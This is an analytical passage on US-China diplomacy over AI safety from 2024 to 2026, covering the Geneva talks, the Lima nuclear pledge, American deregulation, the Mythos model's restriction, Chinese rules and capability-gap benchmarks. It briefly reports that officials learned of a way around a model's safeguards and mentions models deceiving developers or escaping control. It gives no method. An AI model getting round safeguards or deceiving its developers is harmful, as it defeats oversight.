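The two governments described the meeting differently before it began. The White House (2024) announced an exchange of views on how each government understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI systems. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry said both sides had agreed to an agenda that also included global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that left room for export controls. American officials evidently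 expected the subject to come up, because they told reporters beforehand that their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

American officials also kept expectations low. One unnamed official told reporters that the talks would not aim for any "deliverables", and that the Americans would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI. American officials also ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Another unnamed official told the South China Morning Post that much of the world would find the American approach to AI more credible if Washington was seen to engage Beijing seriously, which had little to do with the risks of AI. This is an ordinary diplomatic motive, but a Chinese official who suspected the invitation had a strategic purpose could take it as evidence.

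The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

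The two governments published separate accounts of the talks instead of a joint statement. The White House (2024) issued three short paragraphs. Yang's department posted its version on the Chinese social network WeChat, and Geopolitechs translated it.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda before the meeting | Risks of advanced AI systems | Technological risks, global governance and other concerns |
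| Global governance | Build "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the UN the leading role |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What should follow | Keep lines of communication open on risk and safety | Carry out what the two presidents agreed near San Francisco |

Neither government mentioned the other's complaint or nuclear weapons, although The Japan Times reported that both delegations had stressed a wish to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. The American delegation, like the Chinese, brought grievances to a meeting on safety, but it did not explain what it meant by misuse. According to Geopolitechs, it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which are serious but quite different from losing control of a frontier model.

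Chinese state media emphasised American restrictions. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, who accused the United States of weaponising AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. The newspaper also cited a Reuters report from earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering new controls on the most advanced AI models. If Chinese officials had read that report, they would have arrived in Geneva expecting the restrictions to spread from chips to software, even as Americans asked for their cooperation on safety.

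Other Chinese commentary was friendlier. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) cited experts who saw the meeting as a positive sign and a chance for each country to learn from the other's rules. A China Daily (2024) commentary, republished by Tsinghua's CISS, suggested adding AI governance to the two countries' existing dialogues on other subjects. These articles appeared in official or officially supervised outlets, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear than of what its delegation privately thought.

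### What participants remember

American recollections are harsher than the White House's statement at the time, which called the discussion "candid and constructive". Center spoke on the record in September 2026, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said that the Americans had taken the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found the Chinese professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen not to take the risks of AI seriously.

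The more specific claims come from anonymous sources. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Geopolitechs, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported the complaint that Beijing had sent too many diplomats and general policy officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account from outside government. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

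The published lists of delegates support only part of this. Yang, who led the Chinese delegation, was a diplomat who handled relations with the United States, but he was joined by officials from four agencies that dealt with science, industry, planning or the internet. One of these, the Cyberspace Administration, wrote the country's rules for chatbots. The lists do not show how senior those officials were or how much they spoke. The leaders of the American delegation, Chhabra and Center, were not engineers either, but they worked on technology policy, which made them specialists compared with Yang.

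Karman Lucero tried to explain Beijing's choice of delegation in *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, which Project Syndicate published a few months after the meeting. He argued that the Chinese government saw the talks as mainly about relations with the United States, and that Party leaders thought them too important to leave to technical experts or company executives. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks, which gave the two governments something to cooperate on when the rest of the relationship was bad. If that is right, the delegation suited the meeting Beijing had in mind, but it was still a poor choice for discussing how a model might deceive its developers.

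When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but none took place while Biden was in office.

### Lima and San Francisco, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time while both were president. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this point, which they had not done with anything of substance from the Geneva talks. The leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

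The agreement is narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which normally includes the systems that detect an attack and carry orders. But the sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still let AI analyse radar and satellite data and warn its leader that missiles were on the way. A person would then make the decision, perhaps in a few minutes and based on a machine's mistake. The leaders also did not set up a way to check compliance, and inspectors would have trouble proving that no software in a secret command system could order a launch.

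The same features made the agreement possible. The United States had already made this commitment for its own weapons in 2022, and a State Department official publicly urged China to match it in May 2024, as *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) noted. RSIS, the Singapore school of international studies that published the paper, named human control of nuclear weapons as a good subject for the next round. China lost little by agreeing. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less reason than most nuclear powers to want a machine that can launch them quickly. The pledge did not slow any company's work on AI or change the gap between the two countries, and both sides already agreed that an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster.

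Even so, agreeing on the sentence took a year. Press reports before Woodside had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but none came. Before Geneva, the unnamed American official quoted by Radio Free Asia would not say whether one was likely. In July 2024 China suspended its separate nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which makes Xi's acceptance of the sentence four months later more notable.

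Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal", meaning that it proved the two governments could act together on AI. Those who consider it a unique case reply that agreement was easier because the subject was nuclear weapons. Officials already knew how dangerous a nuclear launch is, so they did not have to settle how dangerous frontier AI is, and neither country gave up anything it wanted. A limit on frontier models would be harder to agree on because the danger is disputed and the limit would cost companies money. The sceptics seem right that Lima is a weak precedent for such a limit. It is a better precedent for other promises that require little sacrifice from either country, such as a promise to warn each other of an accident.

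In San Francisco four days after Lima, the United States opened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The members included Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The United States did not invite China. The members compared testing methods and discussed how to assess the risks of advanced AI, the kind of discussion American officials said they had wanted in Geneva.

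Washington had practical reasons for leaving China out. China did not yet have an institute of this kind, and governments prefer to start with allies because testers who explain how they find a model's dangerous abilities may also teach others how to produce them. But the meeting looked a lot like the "exclusive groups" that Xi's initiative had condemned a year earlier. If Americans complained that China avoided technical discussion, Chinese officials could answer that Washington held those discussions without China.

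### Did China want chips, or did the two sides disagree about the risks?

There are two common explanations for why the Geneva talks achieved so little. One is that China wanted chips and had no real interest in safety. The other is that the two sides had not yet agreed which risks were real, so each delegation raised concerns that the other considered theoretical.

The four unnamed attendees, Center, and Singer all support the first explanation. Singer also writes that a chips-for-safety deal was rejected in 2024, which suggests that somebody had at least raised the idea. The Chinese readout confirms that the delegation protested about the restrictions, but a protest is weak evidence of what a delegation hoped to achieve. American officials had announced that the controls were not negotiable, so Yang's team had little chance of changing them in a single day. The team would have had to object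 anyway, because Xi had done so at Woodside.

China's other decisions fit this explanation less well. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima without receiving any chips in return. Washington tightened the controls again on 2 December 2024, about two weeks after Lima. If Beijing had been willing to talk about safety only in exchange for chips, one would expect it to have refused both times. But neither text required much of China, and it may have been saving its bargaining power for commitments that would.

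Named sources also support the second explanation. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found the American talk of misaligned and uncontrollable AI "a bit abstract", because they cared more about how AI would spread through their economy. Lucero reported in 2024 that many Chinese experts saw these risks as distant, while the export controls were already doing concrete harm to their industry. Later events support this explanation too. Center says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. If Chinese interest in safety had only ever been a way to get chips, researchers would have had less reason to build such tests while the controls stayed in place.

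Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as unaware of the dangers as they claimed, because he says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. The Chinese government had also endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, six months before its delegation reportedly called such worries academic. It is more plausible that officials knew the argument, had scientists at home who accepted it, and still ranked it well below the restrictions they dealt with every day.

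The two explanations overlap. An official who thinks runaway AI is decades away, and who watches his country's companies struggle to buy processors, will sincerely want to talk about processors and wonder why the Americans want to talk about anything else. Lucero found that many Chinese experts thought the American negotiating strategy was disingenuous, or a gambit "to lock China into second place". They had some grounds for this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

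On balance, disagreement about the risks explains more of the record. The two governments reached an agreement when both already feared the outcome, as with nuclear weapons, and failed when only one side considered the danger a top concern. But two meetings are very little evidence, and the nuclear agreement also required less of China. Washington could have tested this explanation more clearly by offering Beijing a limit on frontier AI that bound American companies equally and left the chip controls unchanged, but it made no such offer in 2023 or 2024.

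## Deregulation in the United States from 2025 and what each side inferred

The United States became even less likely to offer limits on its own companies in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and began removing the few federal rules they had. President Biden's main order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share its safety test results. That threshold was above any model known at the time. The order gave no official the power to stop a release. Trump revoked it within hours of his inauguration on 20 January. Three days later he signed a replacement, reprinted by Counsel Stack, that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

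Vice-President JD Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. China was one of 61 countries and blocs that signed it, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

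On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December the international network of safety institutes, which had first met in San Francisco without China, also dropped "safety" from its name. China Focus interprets such changes as a move from safety, which implies a danger that countries share, to security, which implies an advantage to maximise. That interpretation fits Britain's institute, which now has "security" in its name, better than CAISI, which has neither word in its name.

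Congress was less eager to deregulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Three weeks later the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with Trump's statement that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, enforce the chip controls more strictly, and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also calls for CAISI to test American frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work and how to control them.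 The administration thus kept part of the safety agenda under other names, but a Chinese official would have found it in a document about beating China. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

### The turn after Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, credits Mythos with changing the Trump administration's attitude. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he says officials realised that dangerous capabilities already existed.

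Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as nearly identical to the shelved one.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises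 no compulsory licensing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. More than a month after that deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A foreign government could therefore learn that the United States had begun to review its models, but not how strict the review was.

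The government acted much more forcefully on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive questions about cyber attacks and biology, three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

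Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

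In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this a "de-facto licensing regime" run through export controls. He attributes it partly to a suspicion that Chinese users could turn American models against American infrastructure. The suspension hurt an American company, and Chinese sceptics say they want to see Washington take domestic action that involves sacrifice. But the government aimed it at foreigners, so it is poor evidence that Washington would accept a limit applying equally to both countries.

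### Trump on guardrails, September to November 2026

Trump's most quoted remarks came on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He also said the government already held "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Vance was more measured, saying that he wanted to "regulate smartly" but that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

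On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its stated task was to keep America in the lead, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

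In November Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" but feared regulation could leave the United States in "a deep second position", because he believed China did not restrict its own developers (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

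News reports of the Shenzhen speech differ on what kind of regulation Trump opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) says he opposes any form of "globalist regulation", while the Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "robust regulation". The difference is important because opposing globalist regulation leaves room for national rules and perhaps for a deal between two governments, while opposing robust regulation leaves little room for either.

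### How deregulation affected the trap reading

Deregulation most directly affected whether talks happened at all. Gewirtz says the Biden administration had pushed to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda, and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". By the time Beijing was more willing, Vance and other senior American officials were mocking the idea of AI safety, and Washington no longer wanted a dialogue. Officials who think AI safety is nonsense have no reason to ask whether a rival's safety offer is a trap, so much of the silence in 2025 was due to lack of interest rather than suspicion.

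Washington's reversal in 2026 raised suspicion. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and prefers pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. The sequence of events fits that belief, since Washington showed little interest in talks for over a year from 2025 and then proposed them as Chinese models were catching up. It also fits Gewirtz's explanation, because Mythos appeared just before the change, and his explanation accounts better for the timing. If the Chinese observers were right, Washington should have become interested in talks soon after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised it with a model close to the American frontier.

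In May, September and November 2026, Trump also used China as an argument against rules at home. The strength of that argument depends on the rule. If the government held every American frontier model for the full 30 days while developers kept training the next one, American releases would come a month later. An eight-month lead would look like seven, and the delay would not grow with each new model. That would be a real but modest setback, whereas a long ban on training would set developers back far more.

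The argument also damages American credibility abroad. If the president tells Americans that guardrails would let China win, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that guardrails on Chinese companies would help America. American negotiators must then persuade Beijing that a limit is good for both countries while their president says that limits help China.

Reviewing American models creates a different problem, because a government that slows its own companies will want its rival to slow down too. Geopolitechs adds a second motive, to stop dangerous models from spreading. If the United States restricted access to systems like Mythos and China did not, criminals and terrorists could get the same abilities from Chinese models. They could likewise turn to American models if only China restricted access. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, estimates that a Chinese laboratory nine months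 behind would have its own Mythos in nine months.

Beijing has better reason to believe that the United States wants to keep cyber weapons away from criminals, because doing so would benefit the United States even if its lead over China stayed the same. A request to slow down might only be meant to protect that lead. But one proposal can serve both security and the American lead. MacCarthy suggests that independent auditors test all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and that American hosting platforms carry foreign open models only if they pass. He means this to keep both markets open, but a Chinese developer could just as easily see it as an American licensing requirement, especially after the June suspension.

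Finally, a government that removes its own limits looks insincere when it asks others for limits. In the earlier Bayesian example, an offer without sacrifice similarly lowered the observer's belief that the other side was sincere. The Action Plan, for instance, encourages American companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that pressing China to restrict them would contradict American policy and look like a backdoor way to weaken Chinese competitors.

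### "Govern yourself first" and the American reply

Chinese participants in Track 2 talks question Washington's sincerity and tell it to govern itself first. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive AI governance system involving several agencies, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Washington should lead the conversation on safety.

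Americans reply by citing California's SB 53, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules, and the Federal Communications Commission's cybersecurity requirements. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York has passed a similar law. Because the leading American laboratories do business in California, SB 53 applies to most of the companies that worry Beijing.

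The reply refutes the claim that America has no rules, but it doesn't fully answer the Chinese argument. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their plans, but not to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous. The consumer rules mostly apply after someone has been harmed. California also cannot sign an agreement with China.

The administration has also been trying to override state laws like the ones American participants cite, which weakens their argument. Its legislative proposal of March 2026 would replace state AI laws with a federal standard and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A Chinese expert who hears an American cite SB 53 may fairly ask how long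 the law will last. The best answer is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, which showed that deregulation was the administration's policy and not the whole country's.

### China's own rules, and what Americans infer from them

China does regulate AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it has no restrictions. Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and file their models with regulators before offering a chatbot to the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Beijing regulated recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI between 2021 and 2023 because it worried about control of information. The rules on humanlike AI companions that Beijing finalised in April 2026 address addiction and harm to minors.

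Gewirtz notes that Chinese regulators have also stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips that the companies wanted, for fear of giving Washington leverage. Americans would expect the regulators to encourage these purchases. The restriction shows that Beijing will accept slower AI development for the sake of anquan, although the concern here has little to do with safety in the American sense.

| Rules in 2026 | Compulsory? | What developers do | Main concern |
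|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order of June | No | Give agencies access for up to 30 days | Cyber attacks |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Catastrophic risks |
| Chinese rules for public chatbots | Yes | Pass a security assessment and file the model | Content, including politics |

Trump's claim is more accurate for the dangers that American negotiators raise. Sheehan describes a "funny inverse" in which Chinese laboratories, busy complying with regulations, do far less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American laboratories, which have historically faced few regulations. China updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025 to give more attention to misuse and loss of control, but people involved told Sheehan they had put these subjects on the agenda without deciding what they thought about them. A major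 state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has prompted similar doubts. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris summit, in the same week as Vance's speech. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies close to the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the term "research network".

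Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike CAISI and its British counterpart, it does not appear set up to test models itself, although several of its members do. They judge that the government supports it mostly because China wants to take part in global discussions, while the experts inside it seem concerned about catastrophic risks. An American sceptic could say the association exists for show, which would be unfair to its scientists but a reasonable description of what the state has so far asked of it.

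The most recent figures come from the annual report of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Thorbecke (2026) cites two of its findings in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The increase suggests that interest is spreading, but papers do not bind companies, and total AI research may also have grown quickly. The figure for developers is a better guide to what companies do, though some may run tests that they don't publish.

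Americans draw different conclusions from this record. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) argues that the Party's political goals constrain even sincere Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On that view, heavy regulation in China is no reason to trust a Chinese safety proposal. Sheehan concludes that Washington should help improve Chinese testing, because Chinese models will be dangerous whether or not their makers test them. Gewirtz expects China to adopt stricter rules eventually, noting that Beijing at first mostly asked internet companies for censorship and cracked down on their financial and social risks years later.

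MacCarthy believes China has already begun tightening its rules. He writes that it is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He names no regulation, and Xi still presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. If Beijing did impose such a rule, it would give up some of the influence it has gained abroad through open models, and Americans would have better evidence that it feared its own models.

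Comparisons between companies support neither country's claim to be the responsible one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese), and Mistral (European), and its highest grade to Anthropic (American). xAI's grade supports Chinese complaints that safety depends on the company when it is voluntary, while DeepSeek's supports American complaints that compulsory filing has not made developers careful about frontier risks.

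### How much deregulation explains

The distrust began before deregulation. When the two delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, Biden's order had been in force for more than six months and the AI Safety Institute had not yet been renamed. The Chinese delegation protested about American restrictions anyway, and Chinese experts still suspected a plan to keep their country in second place. Federal rules had done little to make China trust the United States, but they were light, and Chinese officials may not have thought they burdened American companies at all.

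Chinese complaints in 2026 also focused more on export controls than on the lack of American rules. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, Thorbecke reports. In The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power it needs. Stronger American rules would not answer her question. Most American distrust has older causes too, including the trade and cyber disputes, and few American sceptics would trust Beijing more if Congress passed an AI law.

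There is little sign that the June 2026 order eased distrust, which suggests that missing American rules were not the main problem. This evidence is weak, because the order was voluntary, its details stayed secret, and the suspension of foreign users followed ten days later.

Deregulation probably did more damage to confidence that American commitments last. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt whether an agreement with one administration would survive a change in American politics. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day in office, so Chinese officials can now cite an example from AI policy itself. A new executive order would not remove the doubt, because the next president could revoke it just as easily. A law passed by Congress would be more convincing.

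Even so, Beijing did not make American regulation a condition for talks. It agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, before Trump signed the June order, and to a standing dialogue in September, when Congress had still passed no law on frontier models.

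## The American case against the talks, and the replies, in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model did much to bring about the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's dialogue with China on AI, but found them uninterested. The announcement of Mythos in April alarmed officials in both capitals, who began quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering talks, Domino Theory notes, and American specialists began arguing about what China would want in return.

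The presidents met on 14 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that day that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He described its aim much more broadly, as the progress of civilization and the common welfare, and gave no details of how it would work.

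Bessent also told CNBC that the American lead made the talks possible. He doubted that the two governments would be having "the same discussions" if China were as far ahead, Domino Theory reports. That explains why Washington felt able to talk, but not why Beijing would want to. He did not say whether export controls should protect the lead. In January the administration had approved limited sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips.

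Keeping dangerous models away from criminals would benefit both countries, whichever of them led. But it would affect Chinese companies more, because anyone can download most of their models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast debate with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire said that the best open models come from China, so anyone worried about open models should first want to constrain China's AI. A Chinese official who suspects that talk of terrorists is a pretext for holding China back could cite this argument as evidence.

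### McGuire's argument

McGuire wrote before the summit that Washington should talk to Beijing but expect no real agreement until China was much further behind. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears a terrorist with a dangerous model. Because China is about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, he expects it to refuse any limit that would stop it from trying, but still to attend talks in the hope of getting chips. Even if China did sign a limit, he says, nobody could verify its compliance, and it probably would not comply.

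He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for a disaster that frightened Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Moscow and Washington. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", the option he favours, by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips or make their own with American tools. He expects this to widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, he thinks, fear American AI enough to accept limits in return for "modest constraints" on the United States, and it would keep its word because superior American models could detect cheating.

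The claim that Beijing uses talks to seek chips rests mainly on the Geneva meeting, and other evidence weighs against it. McGuire writes that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. But Gewirtz, who served on the same National Security Council, remembers Beijing responding coldly to the idea, which would be odd if it saw talks as a way to get chips. Chinese regulators have also stopped companies from buying some Nvidia chips. This suggests that Beijing would not accept just any terms to get chips, though it doesn't refute McGuire, since Beijing may want advanced chipmaking equipment while refusing to depend on the chips Washington is willing to sell.

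McGuire's argument about verification has a gap. If no agreement can be verified today, a larger American lead helps only if better American models can help detect cheating. They might do this by breaking into Chinese networks or analysing power use at data centres, for example, but McGuire does not explain how. The same models might also help China hide its cheating.

In the podcast, McGuire explained that the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China but judged it "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage, partly because officials expected Beijing to treat any limit as a trick. Mallaby objected that the administration had been forced to choose, because a government that names China as the threat and cuts off its chips can hardly recruit it to keep AI from terrorists. McGuire replied that the United States had quietly worked with Moscow on permissive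 action links, the codes that stop a thief or rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. This is a good reply, because the Cold War was at least as hostile as the present rivalry. But the codes are a precedent for sharing safety techniques and a poor one for the limits McGuire eventually wants, since they did not restrict how many weapons either side could build.

### How far behind China is

McGuire's figure of eight months matches what CAISI (2026) published on 1 May about DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. An examiner who knows which pupils answered which questions can estimate the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as the pupils, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

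1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and a better chance at easier ones. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only about two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests, as these CAISI results show.

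| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

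DeepSeek V4 nearly matches the American models on the first three tests, which are public and widely used, but does much worse on the last three, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used. Developers can train a model toward a well-known test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so secret tests are usually a better guide to a model's ability.

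CAISI is not a neutral party, because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, as its parent agency, NIST, acknowledges. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI's average of about seven months comes from a different index of capabilities, so the one-month difference from CAISI's figure means little.

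In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to nearly close the gap when users judged its answers. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found its hacking ability "significantly below" that of the newest frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Arena voters reward pleasant and useful answers, which don't require hacking skill. The government test is more relevant to the talks because hacking put AI on the summit's agenda.

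CAISI also compares only publicly available models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, so in April the best American model was probably more than eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, unless a Chinese company was withholding a model too.

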